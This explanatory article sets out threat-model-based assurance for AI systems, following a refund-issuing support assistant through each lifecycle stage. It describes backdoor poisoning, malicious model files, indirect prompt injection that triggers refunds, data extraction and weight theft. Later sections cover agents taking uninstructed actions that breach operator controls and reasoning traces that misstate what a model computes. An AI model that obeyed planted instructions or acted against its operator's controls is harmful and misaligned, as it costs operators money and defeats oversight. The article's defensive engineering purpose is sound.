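# Threat-model-based assurance frameworks for AI systems across the development lifecycle

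## What is an assurance framework that starts from threats?

An assurance framework is a method for deciding what evidence people need before they rely on a system, and for collecting that evidence. Users of a threat-model-based framework for AI start by working out how someone could misuse, corrupt or steal from an AI system. For each attack, they state what must be true for it to fail and which test or record would show that. They do this for the system's whole life, from design to shutdown, because an attacker can interfere at nearly every stage.

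*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, based on evidence that others can examine. The term is common in safety engineering, and *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) uses it in that sense, to mean generating evidence that machine learning is sufficiently safe for its intended use, such as in a self-driving car or medical diagnosis. Security must also account for people who want the system to fail. Fog obscures a camera's view more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for a sticker that makes the camera misread a stop sign, then looks for another once the manufacturer has dealt with the first.

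### The vocabulary, with a safe as the example

The cryptographer Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, argued that the word "security" has no meaning until one asks from whom, and for how long. The safe trade has precise answers to both questions. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), an American standard, a safe belongs to a class according to the attack it withstands. Class TL-15 covers an attack with tools on the door and front face. TRTL-30 adds a cutting torch, and TXTL-60X6 adds explosives and extends the attack to the whole body of the safe. The number gives the minutes. Suppose a jeweller buys a TL-15 safe:

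| Term | Meaning | The jeweller's safe |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A structured account of what needs protection, who might attack it, with what access and knowledge, by what routes and to what effect | Rings worth stealing; a skilled burglar with tools but no torch, who can reach only the front of the safe |
| Control | A measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack | A hardened plate that resists drills; a device that jams the bolts when someone punches in the lock |
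| Claim | A statement about the system that can be true or false | "This door withstands that burglar for 15 minutes" |
| Evidence requirement | What someone must show, by which method and to what standard, before others accept the claim | Testers attack a sample with the best tools on the market and need at least 15 minutes to get in |
| Evidence | The facts that bear on the claim | How long the door held |
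| Assurance artefact | A record that carries evidence | The signed test report |

A control is easy to mistake for evidence. The hardened plate in a jeweller's safe is a control, and an invoice for the plate is evidence only that the manufacturer bought one. To learn how long the door will hold, the jeweller needs somebody to try drilling through it.

Even a good test of a safe gives a buyer less assurance than they may suppose. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that ratings look so low because testers assume a highly skilled and well-equipped burglar. The US government rates some of its own containers at zero minutes against forced entry, although opening one in the field may take an hour or more. A better drill invented after the test could make any rating obsolete. The rating also covers only the attack that the testers tried. Many formidable safes have locks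 that a practised person can open without a trace by turning the dial and interpreting the feedback, and a test with drills does not measure resistance to this.

Blaze thought the safe trade was far more exact about its adversaries than computer security was. AI has the further disadvantage of being less well understood than steel, whose physical properties engineers know rather well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that much of modern cryptography relies on. Developers adopt many defences because these appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

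### How a language model becomes a product, and where an attacker can reach it

Authors divide the lifecycle of an AI system into four, five or six stages. Dividing it into design, data and training, release, deployment, operation, and retirement is detailed enough to distinguish the main attacks.

During *design*, a team decides what the system is for, which model to build on and what the finished system may touch. An attacker has little to tamper with yet, but can later exploit whatever the team overlooked. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which maps weaknesses to lifecycle stages, therefore lists inadequate threat modelling as a vulnerability.

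The next stage is *data and training*. A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. In pre-training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm with a narrower purpose can *fine-tune* somebody else's model, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of the firm's own examples.

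Anyone who can influence those examples can influence the model. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker inserts or alters training data, or changes the weights themselves. Attackers don't always need to break into a system to do this. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary testing may miss the backdoor because the model can behave normally without the trigger.

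At *release* the developer packages the weights as files, together with configuration settings and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units the model handles. An open-weight developer lets anyone download these files, while a closed-weight developer keeps them and offers access through a programming interface. Downloads bring the risk of *malicious model files*. Some file formats can carry executable code. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pickle, a common format in which an attacker can hide a program that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Safer formats, such as safetensors, do not execute code, but they may still contain weights that someone has altered. In July 2023 researchers at the company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it gave false information, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the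 largest public collection of models, where users could have downloaded it. Fine-tuning does not reliably fix a malicious model. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which a backdoor survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

In *deployment*, engineers build a system around the model. The model takes in text and produces text. The system may add a chat window, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's input. Many systems also use retrieval, in which software looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Others give the model tools, so that certain outputs cause the software to take actions such as sending an email or querying a database. An *agent* is a system that works through a task by using tools and feeding the result of each action back to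 the model.

All of this text reaches the model through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues explain that *prompt injection* is possible because developers cannot send instructions and data separately. In this attack, someone places instructions in text that the model processes, and they make it act against its operator's wishes. The attacker can type the instructions directly. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in a web page or document that the system will fetch later, and may never interact with the system directly. In 2023, researchers showed that text on a web page open in a user's browser could turn Microsoft's Bing Chat into a tool for coaxing personal data out of that user.

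Once the system is in *operation*, anyone with access can send it inputs and study the outputs, which opens three more kinds of attack:

- *Evasion*: the attacker modifies an input so that a model misjudges it. The classic case is a stop sign with small changes that a vision system classifies as a speed limit. Around a chatbot, a likely target is the filter that screens messages.
- *Data extraction*: the attacker finds prompts that make a model reproduce parts of its training data.
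- *Weight theft*: the attacker copies the weights, for instance from badly protected storage. A slower relative of this attack, model extraction, uses large numbers of queries to reconstruct a model's details or build a working imitation.

Operators also change their systems during this stage, for example by fine-tuning again on recent data or connecting another database, and each change reopens routes from the earlier stages. *Retirement* closes only some routes, because copies of the weights, training data and access keys can outlast the service and remain just as useful to a thief.

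### The support assistant

One example is simple enough to follow through all these stages. A company wants to answer customers' questions automatically. It downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on several years of support tickets, and deploys the result as an assistant that can talk to customers, search a store of company documents and issue refunds. The company did not train the original model and cannot see how its developer did so. It does control the tickets, the tuned weights, the document store and the connection to the payment system. Five threats matter to it:

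- T1: someone has tampered with the model file that the company downloads.
- T2: someone submits poisoned tickets, which plant a backdoor during fine-tuning.
- T3: a document that the assistant retrieves contains instructions that trigger a refund.
- T4: customer data from the tickets leaks out through the model's answers.
- T5: someone steals the tuned weights.

### Three places to start

Suppose a cautious manager has to approve the assistant before launch. What should the manager ask for?

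One option is a disclosure template, which developers fill in to describe their model. The best-known forms are the model card, a short document on a model's purpose, training and performance, and the bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components. The manager can use these records to check which base model the assistant uses and under what licence, and to find out who uses a component when a flaw in it is reported. However, the records are weak evidence of security. Nathanson and colleagues designed an unusually thorough bill of materials for AI, with ten categories of information, and concluded that complete documentation did not amount to an understanding of security. Many entries relied on statements by the model's publisher that outsiders could not verify. In the case of T1, a tampered file can come with an accurate description of the original.

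The manager could instead use a control checklist, which lists measures to have in place. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for securing AI, works this way. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, it contains 13 principles and requirements spread over five phases of the lifecycle. A checklist gives different firms a common minimum, and it also catches serious weaknesses that have nothing to do with machine learning, such as poor passwords and unencrypted transfers. It is particularly helpful to organisations without specialists, which seem to be common. Five organisations in insurance, banking and media interviewed for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology study either were unaware that they were using AI or knew the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them. However, an auditor can tick "input filter installed"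 without learning whether the filter stops T3.

Starting from a threat model, the manager asks the team to show that a specific attack fails. For T3, the team would have to either plant hostile documents in the store and report how many refunds went out, or show that the payment software refuses a refund whatever the model outputs. The main advantage of this approach is that a test can refute the team's claim about the attack. Listing the threats also makes it easy to see which ones lack evidence, and it spares the team from collecting records that aren't relevant to any threat.

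Starting from threats takes more work, though, because somebody has to know the attacks and run the tests. It also covers only the attacks that person thought of. Schneier acknowledged that with his own method of mapping attacks, there is always a chance of forgetting one. So a threat model does not make the other two approaches redundant. A team can hardly list the attacks on a system without an inventory of its parts, and a standard checklist is a decent guard against threats that nobody wrote down. The three let the manager draw different conclusions, and only the threat model is aimed directly at whether an attack would work.

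### Three fields with three kinds of evidence

The evidence comes from three fields whose specialists have mostly worked separately. *Supply-chain security* developed around ordinary software and deals with where components come from and whether anyone has changed them. It typically produces signatures, lists of file hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file does) and bills of materials. *Adversarial machine learning* is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. It produces test results, such as the share of attempts in which a backdoor was activated. *Governance documentation* covers model cards, dataset descriptions, risk assessments and records of who approved what.

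In November 2025, Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory described AI assurance as fragmented across three fields. Software bills of materials list components but miss risks specific to models, such as poisoned data. Catalogues of attacks on AI seldom include artefacts that an auditor or a program could check. Model cards describe a model without linking the description to any threat. Nathanson and colleagues proposed the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework in an attempt to combine these approaches for language models. Safety engineers have long used the assurance case, a written argument linking a claim to its evidence, for a similar purpose.

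To judge T2 for the support assistant, the manager needs to know where the tickets came from, whether anyone has tested the tuned model for backdoors, and who accepted the remaining risk. The data team has the first answer, a security tester the second and the compliance office the third. This fragmentation matters if the tester did not record the hash of the model under test and the company has since fine-tuned the model again, because the three documents may each be sound but not all describe the same model.

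## How is a threat model for an AI system built?

To build a threat model, a team first draws a diagram of the system. It then lists what is worth protecting and who might attack it, works out the routes an attacker could take, ranks them, and records what it has left out. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a white paper on language models, bases this process on four questions that security engineers already use for ordinary software: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? Most of the difficulty is in answering the second question, but which problems the team notices depends largely on the diagram.

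### Drawing the system

The team draws each component as a box and each flow of data or commands as an arrow. It then marks the *trust boundaries*, where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a component that will act on them. Checks belong at these boundaries because an outsider can affect the system only through what crosses them.

The support assistant takes in a model file from a public collection and chat messages and tickets from customers. Its document store receives files from staff, suppliers and perhaps customers who attach them to a complaint. Another boundary lies between the model and the payment software, and it is easy to overlook because both run on the company's own servers. A model that reads strangers' text may produce the output a stranger wants, so the payment software should treat a refund request from the model much like one from the public.

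The diagram also needs the parts that other people run. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) advises users of a pre-trained model to include the collection of its training data, even though the provider handles it out of sight. A boundary can also be easy to miss when the data was written long before it was used for training. The company's customers wrote their tickets over several years, when nobody thought of a complaint about a late parcel as training data.

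### Assets, attackers and routes

An *asset* is anything whose loss or corruption would matter. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) sorts the assets of a machine-learning system into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. For the assistant, the obvious assets are the customers' data, the tuned weights and the company's money. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from Intel, includes a less obvious one, a model's test results, because a list of the cases a model gets wrong can guide an attacker.

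The team describes each attacker by what they can reach and what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A *grey-box* attacker is somewhere in between. The company built its assistant on an open-weight model, so anyone can download a closely related model and practise attacks on it for as long as they like. Grey-box is therefore the sensible assumption, even while the tuned weights remain secret.

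The team can find the routes by drawing an attack tree of the kind Schneier proposed, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. T3 succeeds only if a hostile document gets into the store, the search software retrieves it, the model follows the instructions in it, and the payment software accepts the resulting request. Some of these steps are easier to examine than others. An engineer can read the code that accepts or refuses a refund, but nobody can tell from the weights whether the model will obey a given document.

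The same exercise for the other threats gives this table:

| Threat | Asset | Access the attacker needs | Lifecycle stage | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: tampered model file | The base model, and the machine that loads it | Upload rights to a public collection, or control of the download | Enters at the release of the base model; takes effect when the company loads the file | Hostile code runs on the company's machines, or the assistant inherits altered behaviour |
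| T2: poisoned tickets | The ticket archive and the behaviour the model learns from it | An ordinary customer account | Enters in data and training; does harm in operation | The assistant misbehaves when a chosen phrase appears, for example by approving a refund |
| T3: document that triggers a refund | The company's money | Any way of getting a document into the store | Operation, through a connection made in deployment | The company pays the attacker |
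| T4: data leak through answers | Personal data in the tickets | The chat window | The data enter in training; leak in operation | Strangers read customers' details; the company may face fines and lose customers |
| T5: theft of the tuned weights | The tuned weights | A storage password or access key; more slowly, very many queries | From the end of training until someone deletes the last copy | Others run the model, or study it to prepare further attacks |

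An attacker often gets in at one stage and does damage at another, so a team that reviews the assistant only at launch would encounter T2 only long after the poisoned tickets arrived. One threat can also make another easier to carry out. Someone who has stolen the weights can search for wording that makes T3 work, or for prompts that draw out customer data, without leaving a trace in the company's logs.

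### Writing down what is left out

No team can analyse every threat, and leaving one out does the most harm when nobody records the omission. For example, T1 covers only a file that someone altered after its developer published it. If the developer had trained on poisoned data or deliberately planted a backdoor, the company would download exactly the file the developer released, and every check on the file would pass.

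Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider this lack of visibility increasingly common, since firms often build on components whose origins they cannot inspect. They want defenders to state and justify their security assumptions about each such component, even when they cannot examine how its producer works. For the assistant, an entry might read: "We assume, but have not verified, that the base model's developer planted no backdoor. If this is false, the assistant may obey triggers we don't know about." The manager who approves the launch can then decide whether to accept that risk. A good entry also includes an event that would prompt a review of the assumption, such as a change of base model or a new tool for the assistant.

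### Ways of finding threats

Listing threats from scratch is hard, so security engineers have devised memory aids. The most established is STRIDE, which originated at Microsoft more than 25 years ago. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Each is the failure of a property that a secure system should have, such as integrity for tampering or confidentiality for information disclosure.

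Mauri and Damiani's version, STRIDE-AI, applies these properties to each asset in the machine-learning lifecycle. The team first carries out a failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure from military and aerospace engineering. It records what each asset is for, what the asset depends on, how it could fail and what would follow, and then matches the failures to threats. For example, the ticket archive teaches the model how staff answer customers, and it depends on the tickets being genuine. It could fail by containing examples that someone wrote to plant a trigger, which would lead to wrongful refunds. The team would match this failure to the threat of tampering.

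STRIDE-AI is good for finding dull problems. When the team reaches repudiation, it may notice that the archive does not record which account submitted each ticket, which would make it hard to remove an attacker's contributions later. However, STRIDE-AI does little to explain how attacks work. Someone can write "tampering" beside the ticket archive without knowing how many crafted tickets an attack would take.

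Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also start from assets, but for a different reason. They argue that most frameworks have a team check published attacks against the product one at a time, so the team must re-examine the product for every new attack and needs to see into every part of the pipeline. They propose doing the analysis once, from the bottom up. The team records what an attacker could do to the data or the model with each vulnerability, then compares later attacks with that record.

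The method depends on fine distinctions about access. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues separate permanent changes to existing training data, permanent additions to it, and temporary changes to it as the model reads it during training. A customer of the support company can add tickets but cannot edit other people's. When researchers publish a new poisoning attack, the team needs to check only whether it works by adding data alone, in which case it is relevant. If the attack requires altering data during training, the attacker would first have to compromise the training software, which is a different and probably harder job. This check should save a good deal of work, provided the team found the vulnerabilities in the first place and its assumptions about other people's components are correct.

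Catalogues of known attacks supply the technical knowledge that these methods lack. The most detailed is ATLAS, from the American non-profit organisation MITRE. It divides attacks into *tactics*, the attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining initial access, and *techniques*, the means of achieving them. Its entries come from laboratory research, authorised test attacks and real incidents, so a listed technique may never have been used by a criminal. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes a label, introduced in September 2025, for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting.

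ATLAS changes quickly, so a team that consults it should note which release it used. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0 that November and dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026. More updates followed in April, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes releases monthly. It also describes a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and widened the coverage of agents.

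Teams with less time often turn to the lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Its Top 10 for applications built on language models is short, and the 2025 edition has entries that correspond closely to T1, T2, T3 and T4. It covers T5 less directly. An earlier edition had a separate entry for model theft, but the 2025 edition mentions model copying mainly under excessive use of resources, so a team that worked through the ten headings might never consider a stolen storage key. OWASP also maintains a much larger catalogue, the AI Exchange, and a set of verification requirements for testers.

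Shostack + Associates' *Why PHANTOM-B?* argues that existing lists of AI threats do not help engineers working under deadlines. PHANTOM-B is meant to be a memorable counterpart to STRIDE for language models. A memorable list can't hold much technical detail, but engineers are more likely to use it in the meeting where they make design decisions.

Some teams use MAESTRO for agents, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025. It divides a system into seven layers, including the underlying model, the data, the software that runs the agent, and the ecosystem of other agents, and the team looks for threats within and between them. Searching between layers is useful for T3, where a weakness in the data layer leads to a payment through the agent's tools. Much of the scheme will reveal no threats for a single assistant with one chat window and three abilities.

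The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is mainly a vocabulary. The current version is a draft, SP 2400-102, which Vassilev and colleagues released on 9 November 2026 and which is open for comment until 18 December. It succeeds the March 2025 edition, AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them, so that people can refer to a particular attack precisely. (NIST's description of the draft refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the US government's term for AI.)

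Precision of this kind helps when several people share the work. "We tested for prompt injection" could mean only that someone typed malicious instructions into the chat window. Testing T3 requires an indirect injection, by an attacker who controls a retrieved document, against a deployed system with access to payments. If the threat model specifies this, a tester knows what to build and a reviewer can check whether the test matched the threat. The taxonomy does not cover whether a supplier can put a document into the company's store, so the team has to go back to the drawing to find out.

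A small company could reasonably go through its assets one at a time with STRIDE-AI, check the result against OWASP's list and the current ATLAS, and use NIST's names for what remains. The larger methods are worth the effort when a team maintains many products or must assess new attacks every month.

### Would another team find the same threats?

If the threats identified depend heavily on who took part, a manager should be wary of treating any one threat model as complete. This is hard to test because, as von der Assen and colleagues point out, there is no perfect threat model to compare against. They nevertheless tried to test it with their own tool, ThreatFinderAI.

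A user of the tool names the most important asset and security goal, then draws the system using a library of 72 labelled symbols. The software identifies the assets and looks up threats to them in ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a catalogue from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The user decides which threats are relevant, selects controls, and can then estimate losses.

For the study, four experts first modelled threats to a clinical data-sharing platform without using ThreatFinderAI, and listed 44. Two of them specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. Seven other people, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and, to the researchers'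 surprise, a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI.

This is encouraging for firms without specialists, but the study supports only a modest conclusion. It had no comparison group working without the tool, so nobody knows how much the tool contributed. The tool's database held 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. Someone who accepted every suggestion would therefore have missed nothing, though the researchers acknowledge that users still have to discard the less relevant ones. Perhaps more telling, three people fell short even with every threat they needed in the database. Users still had to draw the system properly and recognise which threats applied to it, which the software could not do for them.

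Language models can now write a threat model in seconds, but the problem of knowing the system remains. *threat modeling with llms*, a practitioner's account of trying to automate the work, found mainly that the models invented details of the architecture and produced plausible but naive results. Having a person correct them helped, but took a lot of time. Shostack + Associates' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* calls one AI-written example "a bad threat model", though it grants that language models are great at giving credible answers. These are individual judgements, and models improve fast. But even a more capable model would have to read the code or ask somebody to find out whether the payment software caps refunds, as a human analyst would.

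### Ranking the threats

A team with a long list of threats and a limited budget has to decide which to address first. Teams usually rank threats by expected loss, which is the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its impact. Impact is easier to estimate than likelihood, because the company knows the largest refund its software will pay and can ask a lawyer about fines.

Likelihood is harder to estimate. Suppose the company caps refunds at €200 and guesses that T3 would succeed between 10 and 1,000 times a year. The expected annual loss is then between €2,000 and €200,000. Suppose also that theft of the weights would cost €1 million and has a 0.5% to 10% chance of happening each year, which gives an expected annual loss of €5,000 to €100,000. The second range lies inside the first, so the team can't say which threat is worse. If it replaces each range with a single number, the order will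 depend on the numbers it picks.

More elaborate mathematics does not remove the guesswork. Von der Assen and colleagues worked through the case of a law firm considering a language model for drafting objection letters. Someone estimated that failing to anonymise personal data would lose the firm customers between zero and five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. After simulating 100,000 outcomes, the software produced a middle estimate of 1,822,151 francs. This precise-looking figure came from two guessed ranges, and it is strangely close to the 2.5 million francs that five losses of the maximum size would total. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates cannot be proved correct because there is too little data on AI risks. They reasonably defend the exercise as a way to help people discuss a risk and show how unsure they are.

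The likelihood of an attack on an AI system is hard to estimate from past incidents. An insurer can estimate burglaries from decades of claims, but attacks on AI systems have a short history, and victims may never notice some of them, since a model with an untriggered backdoor appears to work normally. Past frequency is also a poor guide when attackers' tools are changing. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the additions to the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Attackers also respond to what they find, so if word spreads that a shop's chatbot hands out refunds, last year's count of zero attempts is little help in predicting this year's.

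Teams can instead rank threats by things they can check: how much access the attack needs, whether someone has published a working version, how large the loss could be and whether the company could reverse it. T3 ranks high because outsiders may be able to supply documents and the attacker profits directly. T2 needs only a customer account, but the attacker has to wait for the next round of fine-tuning and cannot be sure it will include the tickets. This ranking is rough, but others can dispute the reasons for it, which is hard to do with a bare "likelihood: 3 out of 5".

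### When nobody is attacking

Every threat in the table involves an attacker, but AI systems can also do serious harm without one. PHANTOM-B includes over-reliance among its threats, and *Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) gives an example from the Netherlands. The authorities had an approved algorithm, civil servants who reviewed every case it flagged, and a nominal right of appeal. About 26,000 families were still accused of tax fraud, and the government eventually resigned. For the support assistant, the equivalent would be an employee who must approve large refunds and, after a few hundred sensible ones, approves them all, while the diagram still shows the approval step as a control.

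An AI agent may also do something harmful that nobody told it to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, which excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. The guidance treats a system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, and an AI system as the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another firm's computers on its own initiative.

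If the assistant pays a refund because of a planted document, that is T3. But it might also pay one without any attack, because an angry customer tells a sad story and the model has learned that refunds end arguments. That payment would fit the agencies' definition if it were significant and broke company policy, and their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to firms that deploy such agents. An assistant with three abilities is a mild case, but it would become more serious if the company let it write code or manage accounts.

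Several parts of the threat model change when the system itself is a possible source of harm. An outside attacker has to gain access, but an agent starts with all the access its operator gave it, so the column for the attacker's access lists the agent's permissions instead. A trust boundary has to run around the model, with the important controls outside it. For example, payment software can enforce a spending limit that the model might ignore if it were only written in the system prompt. The agent might still find a bug in that software, and the agencies advise building controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

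The search for threats also changes, because a catalogue of adversaries' techniques is of limited use when there is no adversary. The failure analysis in STRIDE-AI is more useful here. One of Mauri and Damiani's prompts is how an asset could "perform an unintended function", and a team can answer that without imagining an attacker. Likelihood may also be easier to estimate, because the assistant runs all day, whereas an attack happens only if someone attempts it. If the assistant handles 3,000 conversations a day and pays an unjustified refund in one of every 100,000, the company will see about eleven such refunds a year and can count them in its own records. The likelihood of rare and serious actions remains as hard to estimate as before.

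It may be difficult to tell afterwards which kind of event took place. Investigators of a strange refund would want to know whether the model was following a hidden instruction. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Shostack cites Anthropic research showing that this reasoning does not accurately reflect what the model computes. He also cites a similar finding by METR, an evaluation group, from its investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The company would therefore need its own record of what the model read and which tools it called.

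Some claims hold whatever the cause of a bad refund. If the company can show that its payment software refuses anything above €200, or any second refund on the same order, it has limited the damage from a poisoned ticket, a planted document or an assistant that grants refunds too readily. A signature on the model file, by contrast, is relevant to T1 but not to a refund that the model issues by itself.

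## How does a threat become a requirement for evidence?

With a threat model, a team knows which attacks to worry about, but it still has to settle what would convince somebody that each attack fails. It can do this in seven steps. T1, the tampered model file, is the simplest example:

1. *Threat*: someone alters the base model's file after the developer publishes it.
2. *Claim*: every model file that the company loads is identical to the one the developer published.
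3. *Acceptance criterion*, the result that would make the claim acceptable: the hash of each file matches the hash on a list that the developer signed, with no exceptions.
4. *Method*: whenever the server loads the model, a program computes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.
5. *Artefact*: a log with the hashes, the dates and the outcome of each comparison.
6. *Reviewer's decision*: someone who did not do the work reads the log, then accepts the claim, rejects it or asks for more.
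7. *Residual risk*, what could still go wrong after acceptance: a thief may have stolen the developer's signing key, or the developer may have published a model with a backdoor.

The acceptance criterion and the method together form the evidence requirement, and the team should write it down before seeing any results. Suppose a tester plants 50 hostile documents in the assistant's store and three of them trigger a refund. The assistant has failed if the team had agreed beforehand to tolerate no such refunds, but without an agreed limit someone can report "94% resistance" and carry on. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for the US Department of Defense, therefore has developers choose the types of evidence and the rules for accepting it during preparation, before the assessments.

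### Coverage and confidence

A *traceability matrix* is a table that links each threat to its claim, its evidence and the reviewer's decision. Reading from the threats, the manager can spot one that has no evidence. Reading from the evidence, the manager can spot a document that nobody needs. The matrix for the support assistant might look like this, with invented figures in the last column:

| Threat | Claim | Artefact | Decision | Reviewer's confidence in the claim |
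|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | The loaded files match the developer's | Hash log | Accepted | 95% |
| T2 | The tickets planted no backdoor | Report of a search for triggers | Accepted | 60% |
| T3 | The payment software limits refunds, whatever the model outputs | Code review and test log | Accepted | 95% |
| T4 | The assistant does not reveal customers' data | Log of attempts to extract data | Accepted | 70% |
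| T5 | No outsider can copy the tuned weights | Access settings and the report of a trial break-in | Accepted | 80% |

*Coverage* is the share of in-scope threats that have accepted evidence. Here all five do, so coverage is 100%. But if the five claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 30%. If they are not independent, the chance could be as high as 60%, which is the probability of the weakest claim, or as low as zero, because the five chances of being wrong add up to 100%.

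The arithmetic shows why confidence can be low even when coverage is full, but a manager shouldn't use it to approve a launch. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) reports little evidence that practitioners would get trustworthy results from any technique for calculating confidence. Proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. The reviewer's 60% for T2 is as much a guess as the likelihoods teams use to rank threats.

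Coverage is also easy to inflate. If T2 had no accepted evidence, coverage would be four out of five, or 80%. Splitting T1 into four smaller threats, each with its own line in the hash log, would raise it to seven out of eight, or 88%, without any new tests. Declaring T2 out of scope would raise it to 100%. The percentage is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of threats and a record of which threats the team excluded.

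Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, treats coverage and confidence as separate claims. In CASCADE, the method Mohamad and colleagues developed for the car industry, users work from an asset to a security goal, then to threat scenarios, attack paths, requirements and finally evidence. At each level they add a claim that the list is complete, and wherever they use evidence they add a claim that it is strong enough. A reviewer can then agree that the team has thought of every route to the tickets but doubt its test for backdoors.

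### How the wording of a claim changes the evidence

Some claims are much harder to support than others about the same threat. For T3, in which a retrieved document triggers a refund, a natural first attempt is "The model resists prompt injection." Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes claims of this kind as a formula:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

In words, for every input *i* in the set *I* of possible inputs, if the assumptions *A* hold, the output *M(i)* meets the guarantee *G*. For the assistant, *A* might be that the input includes a document from the store, and *G* that instructions in that document don't cause a refund. Burton points out that proving such a formula for all possible inputs isn't practical. A passage of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10<sup>80</sup> forms, so a million tests would cover almost none of them.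 People have to infer the claim from a sample, which is risky when an attacker can choose an input outside it.

It is also unclear what "resists" means. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. Suppose a document reads "Refund any customer whose parcel was over a week late." The assistant should probably comply if a manager wrote it, but if a supplier slipped it in, this is T3. The refund looks the same in the accounts either way. The paper splits security into four properties that a tester can check separately: the agent pursues an authorised objective, each action serves that objective, commands come from authenticated sources, and information flows only where it is allowed to go. "The assistant acts only on refund rules that an authenticated manager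 wrote" is a better claim, although a tester would still have to sample the model's behaviour.

The team can avoid the problem by making a claim about the design instead: "The payment software pays no refund above €50 without human approval, whatever the model outputs." Now nobody needs to predict what the model will do. A reviewer reads the code and looks for four things:

- Only the payment software holds the credentials for moving money.
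- It checks the amount itself and ignores any statement in the request that somebody has approved it.
- Approvals come through a staff login that the model cannot use.
- Each approval is valid for one order and one amount.

A tester then bypasses the model and sends requests directly to the payment software, as the worst possible model might. The tester tries €50.00 and €50.01, an amount in another currency, an approval for €60 reused for €180, and two simultaneous requests. The acceptance criterion can be strict enough that a single unapproved payment above €50 refutes the claim. These tests are also finite, but the reviewer can read the payment rule and reason about every amount, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

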